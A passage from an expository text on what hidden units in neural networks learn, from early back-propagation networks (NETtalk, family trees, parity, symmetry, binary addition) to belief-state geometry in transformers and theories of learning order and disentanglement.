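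The second term removes the freedom to mix units. Suppose two units have perpendicular patterns of equal length and an image patch is exactly 4 times the first pattern. The activations are 4 and 0, so the penalty is 4 if *S* is the absolute value. Rotating both patterns by 45 degrees keeps the reconstruction perfect, but the activations become 2.83 and 2.83, which raises the penalty to 5.66. However, the penalty doesn't determine the axes for every data set. If the data form a round Gaussian cloud, which looks the same from every direction, any rotation raises the penalty for some patches and lowers it for others, and the average doesn't change.

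Natural images are far from such a cloud. The correlation between two pixels depends mostly on how far apart they are, so the principal components of image patches are wave-like gratings that extend across the whole patch. An edge is in one place, so building it from gratings takes many of them, added together at the right strengths. A single short element that is light on one side and dark on the other can cover a stretch of edge. Since a small patch usually contains only a few edges, a set of such elements at different positions, orientations and widths can describe most patches with few units active.

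Olshausen and Field found this arrangement after training on 16 by 16 pixel patches of natural scenes. Their units resembled Hubel and Wiesel's orientation-selective cells. When they trained the same procedure on artificial images made of scattered pixels or of gratings, it recovered those elements, so the edges came from the photographs. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors across an image, also develop edge detectors, though how far artificial and biological networks correspond remains controversial. Sparse autoencoders later applied a similar penalty to the activations of language models.

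### Predicting the next word

A reconstruction task favours hidden features that account for the most variation in the current input, while a prediction task favours features that help predict later inputs. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a network to predict the next word in a sequence. Because the next word depends on more than the current one, the network needs a memory. Elman added context units, which copy the hidden layer's activations from the previous word and feed them back into the hidden layer along with the current word. The hidden units can therefore learn to keep whatever information about earlier words reduces the prediction error.

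The training text was 10,000 two- and three-word sentences that a program generated from 29 words. Each word had its own input unit, so the input patterns for "cat" and "mouse" were no more alike than those for "cat" and "eat". After six passes through the text, the network's outputs came close to the true probabilities of the possible next words. Elman averaged the 150 hidden activations over all occurrences of each word and grouped the words by the similarity of their averages. Verbs and nouns formed separate groups. The verbs divided into those that need an object and those that do not, and the nouns into animate and inanimate things, with people separate from animals and large animals separate from small ones. Words that occur in similar places have similar successors, so giving them similar hidden patterns lets the network make similar predictions.

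Elman reports in a footnote that Tony Plate pointed out a danger in this method. Hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow the same kinds of word. The average activations for such words could therefore be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Plate's remedy was to compare individual occurrences of words instead.

A later network gives better evidence because its analysis follows single sentences word by word. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) trained a network with 70 hidden units on sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". Subject and object nouns occupied different regions along two of the principal components of the hidden activations, so the pattern for "boy" reflected its role in the sentence as well as the word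 itself. Another component separated singular from plural subjects. This difference lasted through an intervening clause until the main verb, then disappeared because nothing after the verb depended on it. Elman warned that such dimensions need not line up with individual hidden units. The network failed when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start, so training had to begin with simple ones.

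The hidden layer can also keep more information than the task needs. Elman's network distinguished successive relative clauses that it could have treated alike without losing accuracy. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained the same kind of network on strings from a small artificial grammar and found that its hidden patterns encoded the whole path taken through the grammar.

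### Beliefs about a hidden source

What an ideal predictor needs to remember has an exact answer when the source of the data is known. Take a source with three hidden states that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, over and over. An observer who knows this rule but not where the sequence started can only assign a probability to each state. Those probabilities are the observer's belief state. If *η* is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and *T*⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of emitting symbol *x* while moving from each state to each other state, the belief after seeing *x* is

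*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

| Digits seen so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

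Three rows give the same probabilities for the next digit but different beliefs. An observer who has seen 0, 1 knows the digit after next, but one who has seen 1, 0 does not. An observer who remembered only the next-digit probabilities would therefore predict later digits less accurately.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such beliefs in transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models. A transformer keeps a list of activations for each position in the text, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences from known sources and used linear regression to predict the ideal observer's belief from these activations.

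One source had three states, and the possible beliefs about its current state formed a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. The regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream on which the activations traced the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and still appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre, so the regression had not simply forced a fractal onto arbitrary activations.

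In a second source, many of the 36 belief states predicted the same next symbol. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states matched the distances between beliefs (*R*², the share of variation explained, was 0.95) much better than the distances between next-symbol predictions (*R*² = 0.31). In this transformer, the geometry appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all layers. The last layer feeds the next-symbol prediction and can drop distinctions that matter only for later symbols.

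The match with an ideal observer is not exact throughout the network. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found intermediate fractals that are closely related to the ideal observer's but not identical. They attribute the difference to the constraints that a transformer's architecture places on how it can update a belief.

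Nobody can write down the full hidden source of ordinary English, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known source to otherwise ordinary text. While a language model wrote the text, Jerpelea nudged its activations at every token (a word or piece of a word) in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one lasted about 20 tokens on average before switching to a neighbour. A smaller transformer then learned from the text alone.

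A regression on the smaller model's activations explained about half the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs (*R*² = 0.49) and identified the active direction for 58 percent of tokens, against 76 percent for the ideal observer. In a control text, the direction could jump to any of the other seven. A model trained on that text reached an *R*² of 0.41 when tested on the ring text, so most of the score came from recognising the directions. The remaining 0.08 reflects the rule for moving between them. The two models performed similarly on stretches before the first move, where the rule doesn't help.

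Jerpelea also asked whether the model arranged the eight directions in a ring. The average activations for each direction formed a ring at first, but traces of the previous direction, always a neighbour on the ring, could have produced it. Plate had raised much the same problem. When Jerpelea used only tokens before the first move, the ring disappeared from the two leading principal components. A more targeted search found a plane in which the averages did form a ring, and this plane accounted for 38 percent of their variance. The true order of the directions fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

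### Which regularities come first

The hidden layer learns some of these regularities before others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out the order exactly for a linear network with one hidden layer. The input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the target is a list of its properties, such as "can fly". Although the network isn't reconstructing its input, the data don't name any categories, so it has to find groups such as birds or animals through the properties their members share.

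A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table of items and properties into modes. Each mode pairs a distinction among the items with the properties that go with it, and its singular value *s* measures how strong the pairing is. Take a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. If *a* is the strength that a mode has reached in the network, then

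*τ* d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

where *τ* sets the speed of training. The factor *a* appears because the signal passes through two sets of weights, and each set changes in proportion to the other. Starting from small weights, every mode grows slowly and then suddenly, and strong modes take off first. From a starting strength *ε*, learning a mode takes about (*τ*/*s*) ln(*s*/*ε*). Without a hidden layer the equation is *τ* d*a*/d*t* = *s* − *a*, and the time is about *τ* ln(*s*/*ε*). With *ε* = 0.01, this gives:

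| Mode | Strength *s* | Learning time with a hidden layer (in *τ*) | Learning time without one (in *τ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The network learns broad distinctions first because they involve more items and more shared properties, and so have larger singular values. Before it learns the finer distinctions, it makes errors that are not in the training data. Learning what all four items share gives the salmon a score of 1/4 for "can fly", and learning to separate animals from plants adds another 1/4. The score returns to 0 only when the network learns the canary-salmon mode, which subtracts 1/2. Saxe and colleagues relate these errors to young children's beliefs, such as that worms have bones. Rogers and McClelland (2003),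 in *Semantic Cognition*, had already compared the broad-to-fine order of learning in an earlier network of Rumelhart's with the development of children's concepts.

Some regularities are too weak to learn at all. For a category of *K*ₒ items that share *K*_f properties, hidden among *N*ₒ items and *N*_f properties in total, Saxe and colleagues define a coherence

*C* = SNR × *K*ₒ*K*_f / √(*N*ₒ*N*_f)

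where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more often the properties occur inside the category than outside it. The network learns nothing about the category if *C* is 1 or less. With an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network can find it.

As with the linear autoencoder, any invertible mixing of the hidden units gives an equally good solution, and small starting weights narrow the possibilities only to an arbitrary rotation. The theory predicts when the layer will distinguish birds from fish, but not which unit will do so.

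The derivation assumes a linear network, nearly uncorrelated inputs, slow learning and small starting weights. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) reports autoencoders that learned the first 13 principal components mostly at the same time instead of in the predicted order of variance. They were learning to reconstruct configurations of the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets in which neighbours tend to point the same way.

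### What theory could explain by 2026

Simon and colleagues count linear networks among the settings that researchers can solve exactly. They report that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions first. Smaller starting weights and greater depth both strengthen this tendency.

Everything in this section depends on the weights moving enough during training to put new regularities into the hidden layer. A very wide network can reduce its error while its hidden activations barely change, because many tiny weight changes add up at the output. Theorists call this lazy training. In one demonstration, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a network with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the three units' directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the error still fell but the weights hardly moved.

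For language, the best-understood regularity is how often words occur near each other. Simple models that give each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, learn only from these counts. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), the principal components of these embeddings correspond, in order, to the strongest patterns in a normalised table of the counts. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to models that predict the next word, where concepts emerge as principal components of the statistics of the training text. Full networks that are nonlinear in both their data and their weights still have no unified theory. Simon and colleagues describe solvable cases that each capture one part of the behaviour.

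### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Many researchers hoped that unlabelled training would make each hidden unit represent one underlying factor of the data, such as the colour, size or position of an object in a picture. This goal is called disentangling. Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the data alone cannot guarantee it.

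The proof extends the mixing argument to nonlinear networks. It assumes that the true factors are independent. Each factor can then be stretched or squeezed separately until its values follow the same bell curve, so that together the factors form a round Gaussian cloud. Rotating the cloud leaves its shape unchanged. Undoing the stretching then gives new factors that are independent and have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, although each new factor depends on all the old ones. A process that converts the new factors back into the old ones and then draws the picture produces exactly the same pictures as before, so no number of unlabelled pictures is enough to determine which set of factors is the real one.

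The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. The random starting point and the training settings often affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

The theorem does not rule out methods that assume something about the data or the model. Independent component analysis can recover independent factors from a linear mixture, up to their order and scale, if at most one factor is Gaussian. Sparse coding relies on a related assumption when it finds edges. Other methods use extra information that is easier to get than labels. Klindt and colleagues (2020) used time in videos, assuming that most factors change little from one frame to the next and a few change a lot. Locatello and colleagues followed their own result in 2020 with a method that learns from pairs of pictures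 in which only some factors differ.

Simon and colleagues cite proofs of this kind for several training tasks, with and without labels. The proofs apply to networks that have reached the lowest possible error on data generated in a suitable way. It is an open question whether photographs and ordinary text are generated in such a way.

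## What features did the first back-propagation networks build?

Researchers gave the first back-propagation networks a target for every output unit but did not specify what the hidden units should detect. Most of the targets came from a person or a dictionary. After training, the researchers examined each hidden unit's incoming weights and activations to find out which features it detected.

### Two families of the same shape

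Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees, and Rumelhart and colleagues presented the same network in a paper that year. One tree has twelve English people and the other has twelve Italians. The trees have the same shape, so each English person has an Italian counterpart. The network receives a person and a relation, such as Colin and "has aunt", and should turn on the output units for Colin's aunts. With twelve relations, from father and mother to nephew and niece, the two trees yield 104 pairs of person and relation, eight of which have two right answers.

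Each of the 24 people and 12 relations has its own input unit, so the person inputs don't encode age or nationality. Any grouping of people in the hidden units has to come from the relations. The person inputs feed one group of six hidden units, and the relation inputs feed another group of six. Both groups feed a central layer of twelve units, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds the 24 outputs.

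Hinton interpreted the six person units from their incoming weights. Unit 1 mainly separates English from Italian people. Unit 2 encodes generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 encodes the branch of the family. Hinton does not name the other three. No person unit encodes sex, because relations such as "aunt" and "father" already determine the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex adds nothing. One of the six relation units only predicts the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that a relation such as "spouse" would have created more pressure to encode the first person's sex. The features therefore depend on which questions the experimenter asks about the families, as well as on the families.

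Most of the person units do not encode nationality because the two family trees match. Both families share the relation inputs, so "father" sends the same signal into the network for an English question as for an Italian one. If people in matching positions also have similar patterns in the person units, the same later weights can serve both families. The network can then learn that fathers are one generation older from the father questions in both trees, six in each, and use the nationality unit to select the right family. Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland found in *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks* that networks trained on analogous tasks commonly extract their shared structure.

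Hinton called the application of such a rule a micro-inference. For example, if the first person is old and the relation requires two people of the same age, a central unit might come on and help to turn on "old" for the answer, which would make that unit a step in a procedure. But Hinton published only the weights into the person and relation units, so the micro-inferences are a proposal about what the central layer does.

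Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 questions and tested it on the other four. An answer counted as correct if the right output was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. The network answered all four correctly from one random starting point and three of the four from another. It could not have done this by associating people directly with answers, because the person in each test question had appeared in training only with other answers, and direct association would have favoured those. In every test, the right answer's counterpart in the other family was also slightly active, as expected if counterparts share most of their code.

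Eight test answers are still very few. *Neural Structural Reasoner* (2026) counts the same data as 112 facts, one for each correct answer, and says they are too few to stress-test generalisation.

Hinton also deliberately made the units' weights easier to interpret by adding weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.2 percent after each update. A weight stays large only if the error signal keeps pushing it back up, so its final size shows how useful it is. Without decay the network reached negligible error in 573 sweeps through the examples, but the published weights come from 1,500 sweeps with decay. Decay can also spread a feature over two units, because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. Two weights of 1 give a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, while a single weight of 2 gives 2² = 4, so two units with half-sized weights can do one unit's job with a smaller penalty.

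### One task, four detectors

The family-tree papers show the units of a single trained network. In their longer chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network repeatedly on one small task and found that different runs produced different features. The network had to tell a T from a C, each made of five squares, in any of four orientations and anywhere on a grid. The distances between pairs of squares are the same in both letters, so telling them apart requires looking at three or more squares together.

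Each hidden unit received input from a 3 by 3 patch of the grid, and all the hidden units had to share the same weights. A trained network therefore contained one detector, copied across the whole grid. The researchers describe four detectors from different runs:

| Detector | Weights | Response to a T | Response to a C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protrusion | Positive centre, negative surround | One unit receives +1 | No unit receives more than 0 |
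| Vertical bar | Positive along a vertical line, negative beside it | One unit receives +2 | No unit receives more than +1 |
| Diagonal bar | Positive along a diagonal | Five units come on | Three units come on |
| Compactness | All negative, with a positive bias | 21 units go off | 20 units go off |

The protrusion and vertical-bar detectors can be read one unit at a time. The end of the T's stem sticks out further than any part of the C, so with a suitable bias the protrusion detector turns on only there, and a single active unit is enough to identify a T. The same is true of the vertical-bar detector if its bias keeps the unit off when its input is +1.

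A diagonal-bar unit detects something recognisable, but it comes on for both letters, and only the number of active units separates them. Each unit in the compactness detector detects even less. It is on unless part of the letter falls in its patch, so it detects only that the patch is empty. The T touches 21 patches, 15 with its crossbar and 6 more with its stem. The C touches 20, 15 with its back and only 5 more with its two arms, because the arms have one patch in common. "Compactness" describes the difference between these totals, which no single unit represents. Someone could therefore describe one unit's receptive field perfectly without learning how the network tells the letters apart.

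The compactness detector was the most common of the four, which Rumelhart and colleagues attribute to what happens early in training. On a hard problem, the random weights at first mislead the output as often as they help, so the error is lowest if the output stays near 0.5. The network can keep it there by switching off the hidden units, which makes their weights from the inputs negative. Some of these weights become positive later, but most stay negative, so many hidden units end up on by default, like those in the trained exclusive-or network, and detect the absence of something.

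The task and the architecture were the same in every run, so neither determines which feature the units detect. According to the chapter, its examples are unusually easy to read, and hidden units are more often "not readily interpreted".

### Filters that work as a set

Plaut and Hinton (1987), in *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, studied units that each handle part of a task. They generated artificial spectrograms showing a sound's energy in six frequency bands at nine moments. Each contained a horizontal track, and the network had to decide whether the track rose at its start. Noise often hid the rise. The network had 54 inputs, 24 hidden units and two outputs.

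When trained on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, the network learned quirks of the noise in those examples and did badly on new ones. It reached 97.8 percent after the researchers switched to generating a fresh example every time. This is probably close to the best possible score, because noise sometimes makes a rising track look flat.

The hidden units' weights were concentrated on the part of the spectrogram where the rise would be. Each unit covered several combinations of frequency and starting time, and several units covered each combination. Plaut and Hinton called the set an "ecology" in which every filter fills a gap left by the others. Whether a unit's weights are good depends on all the other units, so its filter can be fully understood only as part of the set.

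Their second network learned to report the orientation and position of an edge in a 15 by 15 image almost perfectly, using 18 hidden units. These units did not look like edge detectors. Many resembled cells in the retina, with a centre that responds one way to light and a surround that responds the opposite way. Each edge activated many units, and each unit helped to detect many edges. Olshausen and Field's units, by contrast, became edge detectors in a network that only had to reconstruct photographs with few units active, so the name of a task is a poor guide to what the hidden units detect.

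### From letters to sounds

In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) used back-propagation to train NETtalk to convert written English into speech sounds, a problem with real data and many irregularities. The network took in seven letters of text at a time, with 29 input units for each position, and output the sound of the middle letter. The standard version had 80 hidden units and 26 output units, of which 21 stood for features of speech, such as voicing or where in the mouth the sound is made, and five for stress and syllable boundaries.

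The network learned the sounds of the thousand most common English words with 95 percent accuracy. A network without hidden units reached 82 percent, which means that much of the task needs no hidden features. A version with 120 hidden units, trained on the same thousand words, scored 77 percent on a dictionary of 20,012 words.

About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for each input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities, so the researchers studied the layer as a whole. They averaged the hidden activations for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound and clustered the averages by similarity, as Elman later did with words. The broadest division separated all vowels from all consonants. Vowels were then grouped mostly by letter, and consonants more by sound.

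Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated this with three networks that started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, and they could not find units with the same function in different networks. Yet the clustering gave the same hierarchy each time, apart from some details. Activation patterns that were similar in one network tended to be similar in the others, much as a linear autoencoder's task determines a subspace but not the individual units.

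But the training targets partly supplied this hierarchy, because they described sounds by their speech features, some of which apply mainly to vowels and others to consonants. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, removed this help by giving each sound its own output unit. Vowels and consonants still separated almost completely. The vowels then divided by whether the tongue is towards the front or back of the mouth, and after that by its height. For ten vowels, estimates of the tongue's front-to-back position and height from the hidden activations each had a correlation of 0.96 with textbook values.

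Rosenberg then looked for the same order in the spelling of the words. The vowels in "beat" and "bit", for example, are both high and front, and both are often spelled with an *e* or an *i*. A table of how often each vowel is spelled with each letter predicted front-to-back position almost as well as the hidden layer did, with a correlation of 0.95. For height the correlation was 0.79, which is not statistically significant with so few vowels. Front-to-back position was already present in the spelling of single sounds, but Rosenberg suggests that height may depend on several letters at once, in which case the hidden layer had combined them.

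Neither study compared the trained network with an untrained one. Plate's objection to Elman's averages for the word-prediction network applies here too. Hidden units with random weights would also tend to give similar average activations to sounds with similar spellings.

### One consonant before three vowels

Recorded speech provides better evidence that a hidden unit can find a grouping absent from the targets. In *Learning the hidden structure of speech*, Elman and Zipser recorded one man saying nine syllables about 56 times each. The syllables combined *b*, *d* and *g* with three vowels. A consonant's sound changes considerably with the vowel that follows it, though listeners hear the same consonant.

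In one experiment they split each syllable into its consonant and vowel, which gave 18 types of sound, and assigned each type a random code as its target. Nothing in the targets grouped the three kinds of *d* together, but one of the six hidden units came on for all three and for nothing else. Another was on for every consonant and off for every vowel. These groupings must therefore come from the recordings and the need to distinguish 18 types with only six units.

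A third unit was harder to interpret because it responded to both *g* and the vowel in "bee". Only the consonant unit distinguished the two, but that was enough for later units to use the ambiguous one. Researchers now call a unit that responds to several unrelated features polysemantic, and this one appeared in a network with only six hidden units.

Different starting weights again produced different units. When Elman and Zipser trained networks to reproduce the sounds instead of labelling them, some units still followed particular consonants or vowels, and others had no obvious description. A network with eight hidden units, trained to reproduce 15 minutes of continuous speech, had features that they found hard to interpret. They then trained a second network to name the nine syllables from those eight units' activations. Its error rate was 13.5 percent, mostly from one syllable, so the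 hidden layer had still kept most of the information needed to identify the syllables.

### Damage to NETtalk

Most of these readings are based on incoming weights or activations, so they don't show what each unit contributes to the output. Sejnowski and Rosenberg came closest to testing this when they added random amounts to all of NETtalk's weights. Changes of up to 0.5 in either direction had little effect, although the average size of a weight was only 0.8. Accuracy fell gradually as the changes grew larger, and retraining restored it much faster than the original training had produced it.

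Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that no single unit or connection was essential, but their experiment disturbed every connection at once and never removed a particular unit. With the vowel unit fixed at zero, the network might have mispronounced vowels, or it might have pronounced them as before because other units also distinguished them from consonants. One can work out a unit's contribution in the T and C network by following the arithmetic to the output, but NETtalk had more than 18,000 weights, so its units' contributions had to be measured.

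## When do hidden units act as steps of a procedure?

A person can trace an input by hand through a network with two or four hidden units, but not through NETtalk's 18,000 weights. In their 1986 chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues trained several such small networks on tasks with exact rules. One decides whether an odd number of inputs are on, another whether a string of 0s and 1s is symmetrical, and a third adds binary numbers. In each network, later units use the hidden activations as intermediate results, and we can see how from the weights.

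### Counting to find odd or even

In the parity problem, a network must turn its output on when an odd number of its inputs are on. Exclusive-or is the version with two inputs. No input is informative alone. With four inputs, for example, half the patterns in which the first input is on are odd and half are even. Rumelhart and colleagues tried between two and eight inputs, usually without direct connections from inputs to output. They reported that a network without those connections needs at least one hidden unit per input.

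Their networks solved the problem by counting. In an idealised version with four inputs, every input sends +1 to every hidden unit, and the four hidden units have thresholds of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The first hidden unit therefore comes on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are, and so on. The hidden units' weights to the output are +1, −1, +1 and −1, in that order, and the output has a threshold of 0.5.

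| Inputs on | Idealised hidden units (1 = on) | Total at output | Hidden units in the trained network | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 1 1 1 | off |
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 0 1 1 | on |
| 2 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 0 1 0 | off |
| 3 | 1 1 1 0 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | 0 0 1 0 | on |
| 4 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 0 0 0 | off |

The third hidden unit detects whether at least three inputs are on, so it is active when three or four are on. Its step in the procedure is to add 1 to a total that the second unit has brought back to zero. No hidden unit detects whether an odd number of inputs are on.

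The network, trained 2,825 times on each of the 16 patterns, counted the inputs that were off. We can work out the signs of its output weights by reading the table from the bottom row up. The third unit comes on first and turns the output on, so its weight is positive. The first unit comes on next and turns the output off, then the fourth turns it on again and the second turns it off. Counting the inputs that are off still gives the correct output because, with four inputs, the number off is odd exactly when the number on is odd. With three inputs, the network would have to reverse its output.

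The hidden activations depend only on how many inputs are active, not on which ones. The patterns 1100 and 0011 have no active input in common, yet they produce the same hidden activations. Rumelhart and colleagues remark that unsupervised methods such as competitive learning would not readily find this code. Competing units group patterns that share active inputs, so nothing would lead them to group these two. If all 16 patterns are equally common, the count does not stand out in the data unless a target depends on it.

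A network can solve parity without each hidden unit becoming a counter. In cybertronai's *N-bit parity*, part of an online collection that reruns early network experiments, a network with four inputs and four hidden units learned to answer all 16 patterns correctly. Only two of its hidden units followed the count cleanly, one coming on and the other going off as more inputs came on. The other two were most active at middle counts, and their activations also depended on which inputs were on. This happened even though the rerun spread out the starting biases to favour counting. The rerun also coded an inactive input as −1 instead of 0, so it isn't an exact repeat of the original experiment.

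### Comparing two halves of a string

The symmetry network has six inputs, and its output should come on only if the string reads the same in both directions. Eight of the 64 possible strings do. Rumelhart and colleagues found to their surprise that two hidden units were always enough, whatever length of string they tried. Rumelhart and colleagues printed these weights in their shorter paper, after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 strings:

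| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit A | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 | −8.8 |
| Hidden unit B | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 | −8.8 |

Both hidden units have a negative bias, which keeps them off unless their input outweighs it. The output has a bias of +6.4, so it is on by default.

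When the input is the symmetrical string 101101, unit A receives 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0, and unit B's inputs cancel in the same way. Both units stay off, and the output stays on.

In the pattern 110100, every input differs from its mirror image. Unit A receives 14.2 − 3.6 − 7.2 = 3.4, and unit B receives −14.2 + 3.6 + 7.1 = −3.5. Unit A's total overcomes its bias, so unit A comes on. The output then receives 6.4 − 8.8 = −2.4 and goes off.

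Mirrored inputs have equal and opposite weights, so any matching pair cancels. With the wrong weights, pairs that don't match could also cancel one another. The second string comes close to this, because its first pair pushes unit A up while the other two push it down. The weights are in the ratio 1:2:4, so the total is 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. If the ratio were 1:2:3, the same string would give 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 and the network would accept it as symmetrical.

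The ratio works like place value. In multiples of 3.6, the left half of the string contributes 4*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 2*x*₃ to unit A, where each *x* is 1 or 0. The eight possible left halves give eight different whole numbers, from −1 to 6. The right half contributes the negative of the number its mirror image would give on the left. Unit A therefore subtracts the right half's number from the left half's and comes on if the result is positive, while unit B comes on if the right half's number is larger. The output stays on only if the two numbers are equal, which means that the halves mirror each other. The network needs unit B because unit A stays off both when the difference is zero and when it is negative.

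This gives a clear procedure, but its steps don't correspond one to one with units. No unit holds the number for the left half, because each hidden unit's incoming weights encode both halves and subtract them in a single sum. It would also be hard to name the feature that each hidden unit detects. Each comes on for 28 of the 56 asymmetrical strings, and in all 28 the same half has the larger number under a code in which the second digit counts as minus one. Someone who had seen only the strings that activate unit A would be unlikely to think of this rule.

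When describing another run with the same solution, Rumelhart and colleagues mistakenly write that for an asymmetrical string a hidden unit will "turn on the output unit". The arithmetic with their weights shows that the unit turns the output off, as described in the shorter paper.

This solution recurs more reliably than the counting code. cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection* reran the network from 30 starting points, again with −1 for an inactive input. Twenty runs solved the problem, and 17 of those had the 1:2:4 ratio, although the largest weights could belong to any of the three pairs. The other three had slightly different ratios that also kept unmatched pairs from cancelling. The ten failed runs stalled at or near calling every string asymmetrical, which is right for 56 of the 64 strings. With only two hidden units, there are probably few other ways to do the task.

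### Carrying a 1

To add two binary numbers on paper, we start with the right-hand column and carry a 1 if both digits are 1. We then add the left-hand column together with the carried 1, and carry again if the total is two or more. Rumelhart and colleagues drew a minimal network that follows this method for two-digit numbers. It has four inputs, three outputs for the digits of the sum, and two hidden units for the carries. All its weights are +1 except for two weights of −2:

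- The low carry receives the two right-hand digits.
- The high carry receives the two left-hand digits and the low carry.
- The right output receives the right-hand digits, and −2 from the low carry.
- The middle output receives the left-hand digits and the low carry, and −2 from the high carry.
- The left output receives the high carry.

The network adds correctly with a threshold of 1.5 for the hidden units and 0.5 for the outputs. For 11 + 11 (3 + 3 in decimal), the low carry receives 1 + 1 = 2 and the high carry receives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so both turn on. The right output gets 2 − 2 = 0, the middle output gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the left output gets 1, so the answer is 110, or 6.

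| Problem | Total at low carry | Total at high carry | Left output | Middle output | Right output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 + 10 | 1 (off) | 1 (off) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 011 |
| 01 + 11 | 2 (on) | 2 (on) | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 100 |
| 11 + 11 | 2 (on) | 3 (on) | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 110 |

The low carry's receptive field shows only that it detects when both right-hand digits are 1. It acts as a carry because its projective field cancels the two digits in its own column and adds 1 to the next column, at both the middle output and the high carry.

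Training sometimes found essentially this network, except that the left output always learned its answer first, through direct connections from the inputs. But about half the runs failed. One hidden unit could feed the other, but not the reverse, because a connection back would have made a loop. The right output learned before the middle one, because the middle digit depends on the carry from the right. At that point, either hidden unit could learn to detect two right-hand 1s. If the receiving unit did, the other hidden unit had no access to the carry. These runs ended with the correct answer to every problem except 11 + 11, for which they gave 100 instead of 110 (in decimal, 4 instead of 6).

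Rumelhart and colleagues conclude that the remaining unit cannot solve the problem because it cannot "see" the carry, but suitable weights do exist. If the remaining unit has a weight of 2 from each left-hand digit and 1 from each right-hand digit, with a threshold of 3.5, it comes on exactly when the whole sum is four or more. That is when the high carry should be on, and the outputs can use it as before. The failure therefore lies in training, which had settled on weights that no small change would improve. The working weights also show that a network need not compute the low carry before the high carry, even though we do when we add on paper.

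### A spare hidden unit

Adding a third hidden unit solved the training problem every time for two-digit numbers, and the researchers thought that longer numbers might need two or three extra units. In the shorter paper, Rumelhart and colleagues report that they found bad stopping points only in networks with just enough connections for the task. Extra connections give training more directions to move in, and so more ways around a bad stopping point. How well this works depends on how the rest of the network is connected. The network in cybertronai's *Binary addition (two 2-bit numbers)* had no direct connections from inputs to outputs and none between hidden units. Only 3 of 50 runs succeeded with three hidden units, and none succeeded with two.

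The three hidden units in the network that Rumelhart and colleagues printed no longer matched the two carries. One came on when the sum was less than two. Another came on when neither right-hand digit was 1, and it helped produce the right-hand output in the same way as the hidden unit in the trained exclusive-or network. The researchers described the conditions for the third only as "more complex".

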